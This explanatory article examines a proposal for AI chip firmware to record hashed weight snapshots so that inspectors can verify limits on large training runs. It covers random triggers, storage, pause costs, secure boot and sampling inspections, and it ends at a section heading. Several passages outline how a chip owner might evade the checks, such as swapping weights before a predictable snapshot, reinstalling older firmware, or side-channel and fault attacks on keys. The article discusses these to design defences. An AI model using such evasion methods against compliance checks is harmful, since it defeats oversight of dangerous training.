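# Weight Snapshots on AI Chips as a Way to Verify Rules on Large Training Runs

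## What the proposal is meant to verify

Weight snapshots are a proposed way to check whether the owner of many AI chips has used them to train a model that a law or treaty forbids. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) described the idea. Its title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Low-level software on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory, and inspectors would later check these fingerprints against the owner's records of its training runs. The proposal is a form of verification, a term that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses for anything that raises one party's confidence in another's compliance, mostly by exposing violations.

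A forbidden training run looks like a permitted one, since both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Biological weapons inspectors face a similar problem because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) uses that example and places AI data centres somewhere between fermenters and missile silos, which are stationary and visible to outsiders. A government that cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones may stop both. Shavit saw signs of this in the US export controls of October 2022, which denied China high-performance chips partly out of concern about weapons and human rights abuses.

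Shavit modeled the proposal on nuclear safeguards. The same types of centrifuge enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, but for a bomb the operator runs them longer and in a different configuration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states with nuclear power keep to the permitted use. War on the Rocks uses this comparison only as a source of methods, because some arms control treaties rested on rough parity between rivals, and an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can also be copied, and its holder can do this without leaving a trace.

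### Models, chips and fingerprints

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn inputs into outputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training usually starts from random weights. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. The proposal concerns large training runs, meaning those that use more than an agreed number H of FLOPs.

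AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. The Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip when the proposal appeared, performs at best about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOPs would need about 12,900 chips for 90 days. In practice it would need more, because no run keeps its chips fully busy. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips. Each chip holds a weight shard of millions or billions of values, and the shard changes with every training step.

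A shard makes a good fingerprint of a training run because it is almost entirely determined by the random starting point, the settings, and the training data in their exact order. The proposal would capture the shard using firmware, the software that controls a chip beneath the owner's programs. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the shard, and compute a hash of the copy, a short digest that in practice only that exact data can produce. The copy and hash together form a weight snapshot. The owner keeps the copy and the inspectors get the hash, which reveals next to nothing about the model but lets them tell if the owner later shows them different data.

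The owner also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the code and settings, the ordered training data, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training.

### Prover and Verifier

Work in this field often refers to a Prover and a Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces both names to computer security. The Prover is the company or state that owns the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules. The Verifier is the regulator, foreign government or international body that checks whether it does.

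In the domestic case, a government oversees companies on its own territory. It can fine or prosecute them and require them to keep records, as it already does for financial transactions. In the international case, the Prover may be a state, with skilled hackers and perhaps influence over a chipmaker. States have accepted intrusive checks before when they gained the same assurance in return. Shavit cites the random US inspections of Russian missiles under the START treaties. For AI, the international case remains hypothetical. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, while President Trump said the US would not slow down.

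Shavit assumes that the Prover is a covert adversary, meaning that it may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it expects still to appear compliant. This makes the Verifier's task easier, because it only has to make a forbidden run likely enough to be detected, not impossible. It also means that the system cannot stop a Prover that breaks the rule openly and accepts the consequences. Shavit looks for the smallest set of actions that a Verifier could demand and still detect violations with high probability. These demands should cost little and keep the Prover's weights, data and settings secret.

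### The rules it could serve

Once the Verifier has a reliable record of a run, it can check many kinds of rule against that record. The main ones are these:

- A ceiling on training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOPs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would have crossed that line.
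- A duty to obtain approval. The same draft allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs only with approval and monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found approval before training in four of the eight proposed agreements they compared.
- A duty to report. Under the EU AI Act, in the text that appears as the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold.
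- A limit on data. A rule might bar code that exploits security flaws from a language model's training text.
- A limit on methods. It might cap the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which the computer adjusts a model according to rewards for its attempts.
- A benchmark ceiling. Shavit suggests a combined form: a model that has had more than X FLOPs of reinforcement learning on writing code may not exceed performance Y on test Z.
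- Required safety work. A developer might have to add safety training to any model that would otherwise pose a severe risk of accidents.

Some of the simpler rules are already law, but there is no reliable means of checking compliance. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOPs, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to check that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Illinois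 has since required yearly outside audits, but an auditor who starts from a company's records has no obvious way to learn of a run the company left out. Snapshots are supposed to make such runs detectable.

Some rules are harder to check than others. Baker and colleagues think that a Verifier could confirm a property of 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily of all of it, because training on the last small portion takes little computing. Low compute thresholds are also hard to verify. Four H100s working at full speed for a month perform 10^22 FLOPs, and a random inspection of a large stock of chips would rarely select those four. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not rely on random selection, since it bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and at first gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Snapshots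 with random inspection suit higher thresholds, nearer to those in current law.

A rule that a Verifier can check is not necessarily a useful one. Shavit conceded in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict a model's practical abilities from its training compute, and Baker and colleagues likewise leave the choice of good rules to other work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, addresses the intermediate step of translating broad safety goals into claims that someone can check.

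### What it leaves alone

The proposal covers little besides the creation of large models on specialised data-centre chips. It does not cover small-scale training, which often needs only a few consumer graphics cards. Shavit accepts that small models can do serious harm, as can existing large models after a little further training. But to enforce rules on small-scale training, governments would have to police personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Restricting the system to large runs also limits what an authoritarian Verifier could do with it.

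The proposal also does not control weights after training. If a forbidden run succeeds, its owner can copy the weights without being detected, and others can then run the model on consumer hardware, because using a model requires far less communication between chips than training it. Shavit leaves the spread and misuse of finished models to other laws. Curtis and Wyckoff add in their summary of the proposal that it does not address models that already exist when it takes effect and may miss chips already on the market.

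### Five premises

Shavit's stated aim was to identify a set of open problems whose solution would be enough to make the proposed system work, and to invite criticism and counter-proposals. If some of the problems can't be solved, the design would have to change or offer weaker guarantees. Parts of the design have since appeared in other plans. For example, three of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for re-running declared computations.

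What holds the design together is a chain of guarantees, which comes down to five premises.

1. The Verifier knows of the chips. Anyone who trains a large forbidden model has to do it on chips that appear in a chip directory, a register of owners that governments would build up by following chips from the few factories able to make them.
2. The chips log snapshots truthfully. They run the agreed firmware and can show this by attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware it is running. An owner with unlimited access to a chip may be able to defeat these protections, so inspectors also look for signs of physical tampering.
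3. Inspection reaches at least one chip from any large run. Inspectors pick chips at random, and enough of them that a Prover who hides the logs of a whole run will probably fail.
4. The transcript matched to the snapshot is authentic. It describes the run that actually produced the snapshot. If the Prover supplies a false transcript, the Verifier's tests expose it. The chief test is segment re-execution: the Verifier has a short stretch of training repeated from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.
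5. An authentic transcript shows whether the Prover broke the rule.

If all five premises hold and the Prover cooperates at each step, the scheme detects a violation with high probability. Refusing to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a Prover who wants to avoid detection will target the part least likely to catch it.

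### A forbidden run from start to discovery

Suppose that a treaty requires approval for any run above 10^26 FLOPs. A company owns 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. It uses 10,000 of them to train an unapproved model and says they are running small experiments. All 100,000 are in the chip directory because the company bought them through the monitored supply chain (premise 1). If it had obtained the 10,000 in secret, they would not be in the directory, so inspectors could not sample them and the run would probably go unnoticed.

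At full speed, the run passes the limit of 10^26 FLOPs after 116 days. Snapshots from before then cannot prove a violation, since the company could still have stopped in time. The run continues for another 116 days, to twice the limit. At Shavit's illustrative rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 10,000 chips save about 116,000 snapshots in that second half, and each holds a piece of a model already over the limit (premise 2).

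Inspectors now ask to see a random sample of the company's chips, by serial number. One chip in ten took part in the run, so a sample of 44 has about a 99% chance of including at least one that did (premise 3). A smaller run hidden in a larger stock would require a much larger sample. The inspectors find a hash on one of the 44 chips that matches no approved run.

The company must produce the weight shard behind that hash and a transcript that leads to it. It must provide a transcript for every snapshot on the sampled chips, even those from small experiments, because a single shard does not show how large the run was. The company can refuse, which suggests that it has something to hide. It can invent a small experiment that supposedly produced the shard, but the results will not match when the inspectors have parts of the invented run repeated on a neutral cluster, a set of isolated computers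 that both sides trust (premise 4). Or it can hand over the true transcript, from which the inspectors calculate a total well above 10^26 FLOPs (premise 5).

In Shavit's example figures, the Verifier discovers a violation within 30 days of the end of the training run. By then the company has its model and may have copied it, so the deterrent is the penalty it can expect. A Verifier that wants to step in sooner can set its detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and inspect chips on a rolling basis, but this requires more inspections.

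## How a chip records a weight snapshot

The hash that inspectors find on a sampled chip is the one piece of evidence about a run that comes from the chip and not from the Prover. The firmware has to produce it without the owner's help, in the middle of a run that the owner may want to hide, and without slowing honest work too much. Shavit describes the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the chip drop its current task, and briefly freezes the chip.
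2. The firmware copies the weight shard from the chip's memory to the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip. The host saves the copy in long-term storage that belongs to the Prover.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region of memory, using a publicly agreed hash function. It does this on the chip's own processor, which is fast enough to make the hash cheap.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that no other program can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash with the chip's secret key and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
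5. The chip resumes training. If it uses a server, it must first receive an acknowledgement.

To record a snapshot, the firmware must be able to interrupt the chip, read its memory and run code on its processor. Existing chips seem to have suitable parts. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small auxiliary processors, some of which run a system controller with access to everything on the chip, including the memory. Nvidia would still have to write or approve the new firmware. Another company could supply a network card that reads the chip's memory, but the data would pass through several components before reaching the card, and a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify it. If a chip lacks attestation hardware, Shavit proposes permanently attaching the chip to a host processor that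 has such hardware and letting that processor direct the logging.

### Why the moment must be random

An owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards. A few seconds' warning could be enough. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and its link to the host carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so at full speed the chip can empty its memory in 1.25 seconds.

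Shavit therefore gives every clock cycle the same tiny probability of triggering a snapshot. A chip with 1.5 billion cycles per second goes through 1.3 × 10^14 of them in a day. For an average of one snapshot every ten days, the probability per cycle has to be about 1 in 1.3 × 10^15. The number of snapshots in t days then follows a Poisson distribution with mean ft, where f is the average number per day. The chance of at least one snapshot is

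1 − e^(−ft).

Under a process like this, a chip that saved a snapshot a minute ago is exactly as likely to save another in the next minute as a chip that last saved one a month ago. If snapshots came at a fixed interval of ten days, the owner could train freely for most of that time and clear the chip's memory before the next snapshot.

The random numbers must also come from a source that the owner's software cannot read or predict. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses the same principle to check training on an untrusted GPU. A protected processor audits some of the training steps and keeps the schedule secret, so whoever controls the GPU doesn't know in advance which steps will be audited.

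### Why the Prover keeps the shard as well as the hash

A shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values even with each weight rounded to a single bit. This number has about 300,000 digits, and real shards can be thousands of times larger. Two different runs will not produce the same shard by accident, so a transcript that leads to the shard is strong evidence of where it came from. A Prover might still try to construct a false transcript that fits.

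Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights, and changing a single bit among a billion weights produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. The Verifier therefore can't rely on recomputing the shard from the transcript and comparing its hash with the one from the chip, so the Prover needs to store shards.

Repeating a training run can produce different weights because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1010. Baker and colleagues explain that GPUs run faster when they do not have to add numbers in a fixed order, so the rounding errors can vary between repetitions. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so these small differences carry forward and two repetitions of the same run gradually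 drift apart.

So the Verifier makes two comparisons, one exact and one approximate. The Prover loads the stored shard into the neutral cluster, which hashes it. If the result equals the hash from the chip, the shard is precisely what the chip had in its memory at that moment. The cluster then repeats the stretch of training that supposedly led to the snapshot (segment re-execution) and compares the stored shard ω with the recomputed shard ω′:

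‖ω − ω′‖₂ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The tolerance ε depends on the amount of rounding noise and on the number of training steps that the cluster repeats. Shavit states this test for full checkpoints, but it also works for a single shard. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the same two comparisons to let customers check a company that fine-tunes a model for them. Matching hashes confirm that the data is intact, and numbers that match within a tolerance confirm that the computation was correct.

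If the Prover deletes the shard, nobody can recover it from the hash. The Verifier would know that the chip held some data at the time, but not what it was. So the rules must require the Prover to keep every shard until the Verifier has finished with it, and a missing shard must count as a refusal to cooperate.

Exactly repeatable training would remove this burden, and some developers have come close to it. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on what it described as fully deterministic infrastructure. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the training software Megatron-LM is meant to produce identical checkpoints when the same job runs twice on the same hardware and software. However, *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to check training that tolerates small numerical differences, describes exact repetition as difficult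 to deploy in training optimised for speed. The neutral cluster would also have to reproduce the Prover's hardware and software very closely, so a scheme that has to cover many companies can't rely on exact repeatability.

### Finding the weights in memory

During training, a chip's memory holds the weights along with training examples, intermediate results, gradients (the adjustments the chip has just calculated) and the optimizer's records of earlier adjustments. Different programs put the weights in different places. *ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a GPT-2 model with about 1.5 billion weights used 1,044 separate blocks of memory, totaling 30.8 GB. To the firmware, these blocks are just addresses and numbers, with nothing to mark which are weights.

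The firmware could copy everything in memory. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the developer later supplies full memory snapshots that match the hashes, together with the code and input data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. The firmware then doesn't need to identify the weights when it takes the snapshot, but the copies are larger, and somebody still has to work out later which numbers are weights.

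Shavit suggests checking retroactively that the recorded memory holds the weights. The firmware records the regions that supposedly contain them, along with a copy of the compiled code on the chip. Inspectors later match the compiled code to source code that the Prover provides, and analyse how the program allocates memory. Developers of standard tools such as PyTorch could help by having their software allocate memory in a way that is easy to check. Most Provers will not want to show their source code to the Verifier, so the analysis may need the same protections as the check of the transcript.

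A stricter option is to require approval in advance. The Prover certifies that its code will keep the weights in a specific region, a server trusted by the Verifier checks and signs the code, and the firmware runs only signed code. Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on its phones. Shavit considers this option more invasive. It would also inconvenience researchers who change their code several times a day, since each new version would need another signature. Retroactive analysis doesn't interrupt daily work, but if it fails, the inspectors find out only after the run that they cannot interpret the snapshot.

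Baker and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which the Prover, each time it loads a job, declares in a standard format which memory locations will hold the weights. System software on the cluster then checks the declaration against the code or the job's behavior as it runs. For example, weights should take part in the operations that combine results from different chips during training. Baker and colleagues warn against a simpler test that looks for weights in the data leaving the cluster, because a Prover could encode the weights in output that looks harmless.

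Work by Huang and colleagues suggests that such tests may be possible. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and their system uses the instructions that launch a kernel to infer which blocks of memory it uses. A block that changes once at the end of every training step would be a good candidate for weights. They checked all 162 kernels whose behaviour was not documented in advance, and found that each used only the blocks named in its launch instructions. But these kernels came from ordinary programs whose developers had nothing to hide. A kernel can also reach memory indirectly, through addresses that do not appear in the launch instructions. Their system can catch this by adding checks to the kernel's own code, and a Verifier facing an uncooperative Prover would probably have to require something similar.

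### Where to keep the hash

A chip can easily store its own snapshot hashes. With a common 32-byte hash and one snapshot every ten days, they would take up little more than a kilobyte per year. Local storage also works in a data centre with no outside connection, which a security-conscious Prover may prefer. However, the Verifier can't see the hashes until it inspects the chip, and if the chip burns out or disappears, its record is lost.

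Local storage also has to resist deletion. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip keep a count of the records it has produced, for example by burning tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. If the count is 40 and the Prover presents 38 records, two are missing. The chip's trusted software would sign the count together with a fresh random number from the Verifier, so that the Prover can't reuse an old answer.

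With a central server, the Verifier has each hash within moments and the Prover cannot erase it later. The Verifier can also check the total number of hashes. If 100,000 working chips each save an average of 0.1 snapshots per day, the server should receive about 10,000 hashes daily, with a standard deviation of 100. A 5% shortfall would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the Verifier could notice that a large group of chips had stopped reporting without visiting any of them, provided it knew how many chips were switched on. It could not draw this kind of conclusion from a single chip's record, because at that rate one working chip in 20 will save nothing in 30 days.

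The drawback is that the chips depend on the server. If the server or the connection fails, every chip that tries to save a snapshot stops and waits, and the training run stops too. A Prover in an international agreement may not accept that a foreign-controlled machine can halt its data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which chips hand over their records periodically and slow down only if no confirmation arrives within an expected time. This tolerates short failures, but the Verifier can still slow the chips down.

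### What the pauses cost

Chips that train a large model work in step, so a pause on one chip soon leaves the others waiting for its results and can stall the whole run. Shavit recognises this delay but does not estimate its size. The following figures are a rough illustration, not Shavit's, and assume that every snapshot stalls the entire run for two seconds.

| Snapshots per chip per day | Pauses per day, 100,000 chips | Share of the day lost, 100,000 chips | Share of the day lost, 10,000 chips | Chance that a chip has a snapshot after 30 days |
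|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 23% | 2.3% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 26% |

Some of the pauses would overlap, which lowers the 23% to about 21%, but this is still high. Shavit thinks that Provers would accept a 1% increase in costs much more readily than 20%, and at 0.1 snapshots per day the largest runs would be close to the 20% figure. A tenfold reduction in frequency makes the pauses tolerable but leaves three out of four chips without a snapshot after 30 days, so inspectors would need to examine more chips or wait longer. At 0.01 snapshots per day, a chip needs 300 days to reach the same 95% chance of having recorded a snapshot.

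The lost training time grows with the size of the run, which is a problem because the scheme is aimed at the largest runs. It also depends heavily on the assumption that each pause lasts two seconds. In theory, an H100 could send its full memory to the host in less time than that, but existing tools are much slower. Stoyanov and colleagues tested a tool that freezes a GPU program and copies its state so that the program can continue after a crash. On an H100, it took about half a second to halt the training of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and another 28 seconds to copy its GPU state to the host. The job used 58 GB of GPU memory, so the copy ran at roughly 2 GB per second, a thirtieth of the link's capacity. With pauses of 28.5 seconds and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 100,000 chips would be paused 96% of the time.

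Firmware made for snapshots should be faster, because the tool also clears the program from the GPU, which a snapshot doesn't require, and copies everything in memory when only the weights matter. A shard of 5 billion weights at two bytes each is 10 GB, which the H100's link could transfer in about 0.16 seconds. Newer chips have more memory as well as faster links, so they shorten the pause for copying a full memory only if link speed grows by a larger factor than memory.

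Storage costs less than the pauses. At 10 GB per shard, 100,000 chips averaging 0.1 snapshots a day each would produce 100 TB a day. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a 2 TB drive and $2 per hour for an H100, the new drives would cost $4,500 a day and the chips $4.8 million. The Prover could reuse the drives after each inspection. Copying each chip's full 80 GB of memory would raise the storage cost to $36,000 a day, still below 1% of the cost of the chips.

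### Copying without a long pause

To cut the lost training time to 1% for 100,000 chips at 0.1 snapshots a day each, each pause would have to last less than 0.09 seconds. That is too short to send 10 GB to the host, but the chip might not need to pause for the whole transfer. A training step changes the weights only at its end, so the firmware could copy them in the background for most of the step.

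Huang and colleagues built a system that works along these lines for entire GPU programs. It pauses the program for less than a millisecond, then copies the memory while the program runs. Before a kernel changes a block that the system has not copied yet, the system duplicates the old contents elsewhere in the GPU's memory. This technique is called copy-on-write. Ordinary computer processors have long supported it in hardware, but GPUs do not, so the system has to predict in software which blocks each kernel will change. If a prediction is wrong, the copy may mix weights from before and after an update. The system would then detect the error and restart the copy, though this never happened in their tests. They ran most of these tests on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and not on a large synchronised run.

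A mixed copy would make an honest Prover look guilty, because the stored weights would not match the firmware's hash of the true weights. It would be safest for the firmware to hash the shard while the chip is frozen and, at the same time, make a temporary duplicate that the host can copy later. The duplicate takes up memory that a training run would otherwise use, 10 GB in the example. The firmware could instead compute the hash after the chip resumes, but it would then have to protect the duplicate from the owner's programs until the hash was finished.

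The hash itself may fit into such a short pause. Huang and colleagues computed a checksum over 50.6 GB of GPU memory in 0.155 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds per 10 GB. Their checksum detects accidental errors but does not protect against someone who deliberately searches for other data with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash protects against this but takes more computation. The 1% target looks achievable if the hash takes no more than two and a half times as long as the checksum. The firmware would also have to stop the chip much faster than the tool of Stoyanov and colleagues, which took half a second just to halt a program, several times the allowed pause.

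### One trigger for all chips

Most of the lost training time comes from chips pausing at different times. If they all saved a snapshot at the same random moment, the run would need only one pause for all of them. Even hourly shared snapshots, at two seconds each, would pause training for only 48 seconds a day, or 0.06% of the time. The Verifier would also get hashes for every part of the model from the same instant, which would make it easier to tell which chips were working together.

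Shavit mentions this possibility in a footnote and points out the difficulty with it. A central server would have to signal the chips through a network that the Prover controls, so the Prover could hold the signal back for a few seconds and swap the weights before passing it on. A strict time limit on the response might help, but it would have to be shorter than the time needed to swap the weights, and ordinary network delays could then make honest chips look suspicious. The chips could instead calculate the moments from a shared secret, without any signal, but an owner who extracted the secret from one chip would know the schedule of all the others.

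A shared trigger also raises the risk of missing a run. With independent triggers at a rate of 0.1 per day, about 95% of the chips in a 30-day run will have saved at least one snapshot, and it is practically impossible for thousands of chips all to have saved none. With a shared trigger at the same rate, there is a 5% chance that no chip has a snapshot, in which case inspecting more chips would not help. Triggering more often reduces this risk, and the total pause is short enough to allow it. Storage then becomes the larger expense. One shared snapshot of 100,000 shards at 10 GB each takes up a petabyte, or $45,000 of drives at the earlier price, and the Prover's storage system would have to receive it all at once.

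### No complete prototype yet

The crash-recovery tools can freeze a GPU and copy its memory. But they run as ordinary software under the owner's control, on jobs whose owners want the copy to succeed, so they don't show that the whole procedure works. In April 2026, Ansari classified the group of mechanisms that includes Shavit's snapshots as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. A prototype would need firmware that combines a hidden random trigger, a reliable way to find the weights and a protected hash.

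A snapshot mechanism would also have to work in a run with thousands of chips. As of February 2025, the tool of Stoyanov and colleagues did not support jobs spread over several machines, because all the machines would have to coordinate. A snapshot is simpler because it needs the memory of only one chip, but the rest of the run has to wait while that chip is frozen. Some programs treat an unresponsive GPU as failed and restart its task. Long training runs already have to handle failures. Stoyanov and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. Independent snapshots at a rate of 0.1 per chip per day would add 1,600 short pauses a day to a run of that size, so developers would have to adapt their training software to treat them as routine.

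Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that logging weights on chips would take one to five years to develop. They thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips too, even though the record is more useful when the chip has strong security.

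## Whether the chip's record can be trusted

A snapshot hash is useful as evidence only if the chip's owner could not have prevented or falsified it. The owner keeps the chips in its own buildings, and its staff can take any of them to a laboratory. Shavit assumes that the Prover has this unlimited physical access and may be a state whose hackers can attack the hardware, software or supply chain. However, the Prover is a covert adversary, so it will avoid any method inspectors are likely to notice.

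A careless operator is a much easier case. It may forget firmware updates or lose track of chips, but it doesn't hide these failures, so routine remote reports would reveal most of them. At the other extreme, a state that openly leaves an agreement can remove the firmware, but the other parties would at least know that the agreement had failed.

Ansari separates adversaries by their resources. Companies would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can alter individual circuits, but even a state could hardly afford to do this to the thousands of chips that a large training run needs. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

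### What each safeguard prevents

The simplest way to avoid snapshots would be to install firmware that doesn't take them. To prevent this, the chipmaker signs each approved version with a private key, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. The proposal requires chipmakers to sign only firmware that logs snapshots.

The signature check has to start from something the owner can't replace. With secure boot, it starts from code that the factory fixes permanently in the chip. This code checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chain on Nvidia's H100. It runs through three small processors inside the GPU, and some systems add a separate security controller outside the GPU.

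Old firmware can still have a valid signature. If versions the chipmaker signed before the rules took effect lack logging, an owner could reinstall one. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase, and the chip rejects anything older.

An owner could also delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection. Shavit proposes having chips attest at an earlier date that they have already installed it. But each report covers only one moment, so Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to cover the time between reports. An update could permanently remove the option to switch off secure boot. A hardware counter could advance with every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware, so even a short lapse would leave a lasting record. The Verifier could also query the chip at random times and require quick answers, but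 this may be impossible in a data centre with no outside connection.

A Prover might show inspectors an untouched chip in place of the one they selected, so each chip needs a serial number and a secret key that the factory burns into it. A substitute would have the wrong number and could not sign messages as the original. The H100 already has such a key. It signs its attestation reports with a second key, which it derives from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different signing key.

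Someone who opens a chip may be able to defeat all of these protections by changing its circuits or reading its keys. Tamper-evident packaging makes it hard to open a chip and close it again without visible damage, but it does not stop the attack. Tamper-proofing aims to make the attack itself fail. Baker and colleagues consider tamper evidence the minimum for verification that relies on the chip, and tamper-proofing optional as long as inspectors check random chips.

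### A rule that firmware enforced before

Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a similar firmware mechanism. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at about half speed when it mined Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available to gamers. The chip, its firmware and the driver on the host computer checked one another to enforce the limit.

The limit failed within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted it. The company reinstated it in later products and drivers, but by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. The limit lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum abandoned mining.

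Snapshot firmware would have some advantages over the mining limit. Nobody inspected the gaming cards, and owners who bypassed the limit faced no penalty, so they could share their methods openly. A covert adversary has to keep its method secret and risks being caught. But the mining limit first failed because of the chipmaker's own mistake, without any attack. One faulty release with a valid signature could disable snapshots in the same way, and rollback protection would help only after the chipmaker had noticed the error and the chips had installed a corrected version.

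### An inspection, step by step

An inspection has to establish that the chip is the right one, that its log is available and that nobody has interfered with it. Shavit's procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The Verifier selects chips at random from the chip directory and gives their serial numbers to the Prover.
2. The Prover makes the chips available. Inspectors either visit the data centre or examine the chips at a neutral site. AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the Prover can take out sensitive parts such as storage before transport.
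3. The inspectors compare the chip's serial number with the one they requested, both on the chip itself and electronically. This also confirms that the Prover has not secretly resold the chip.
4. They read the snapshot hashes from the chip's log.
5. They check the logging mechanism for physical tampering, including the parts that make sure the chip runs only signed firmware.

Visiting the data centre can be cheaper than moving chips to a neutral site if several of the selected chips are there. A neutral site suits a Prover that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its buildings. If the Prover does admit inspectors, its staff can accompany them at all times, as hosts have done in nuclear arms control. Moving the chips could give the Prover a chance to tamper with them, because it knows which ones the Verifier has selected and controls them until they arrive. The Verifier would need to set a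 short deadline or seal the servers before they leave.

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, or four to five per working day. That leaves less than two hours for each chip, which is enough time to read the log and examine the packaging but not to analyse every chip in a laboratory. So the packaging has to make tampering easy to see.

### Why a sample might be enough

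Hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation and firmware checks, so a signed report alone cannot prove that a determined Prover ran the right firmware. Shavit's solution is to inspect the chip afterwards, because most hardware attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

A Prover that wants to hide a run on 10,000 chips has to tamper with nearly all of them, because most of the chips it leaves alone will save truthful snapshots. If inspectors then pick one of the 10,000, they will probably find either a snapshot from the run or signs of tampering. Ansari favours this approach, in which a state may be able to attack its own chips but not without leaving evidence, and compares it to IAEA inspections.

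Some attacks on a chip leave obvious damage, but others may leave it intact. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU to probe its internal connections is difficult and often destroys it. But an attacker can also measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out a secret key, or briefly disturb its power supply so that it skips a check. Ansari thinks that commercially available tools make both realistic. A flaw in the firmware might allow an attack through software alone. Baker and colleagues describe the industry's record as mixed at best, noting that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies several times.

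Inspecting a larger sample doesn't help if a tampering method leaves no marks, because none of the 10,000 chips will show any. This is a worse problem than inspectors who sometimes overlook damage. In the earlier example, inspectors who examined 44 chips had a 99% chance of picking at least one from the run. If they recognised tampering only half the time, independently for each chip, they would still have about a 90% chance of discovering it.

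The methods that leave the least evidence also tend to be the easiest to repeat. Altering circuits takes laboratory work on every chip, whereas a software attack takes little more work on 10,000 chips than on one. The argument for sampling is therefore convincing for attacks that require opening the chip, but much less convincing for software flaws and stolen keys. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras that would themselves show signs of tampering. These could reveal someone attaching measuring equipment, but not a software attack.

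Chipmakers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't fix flaws in the hardware or the permanent startup code. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

### Attestation on current AI chips

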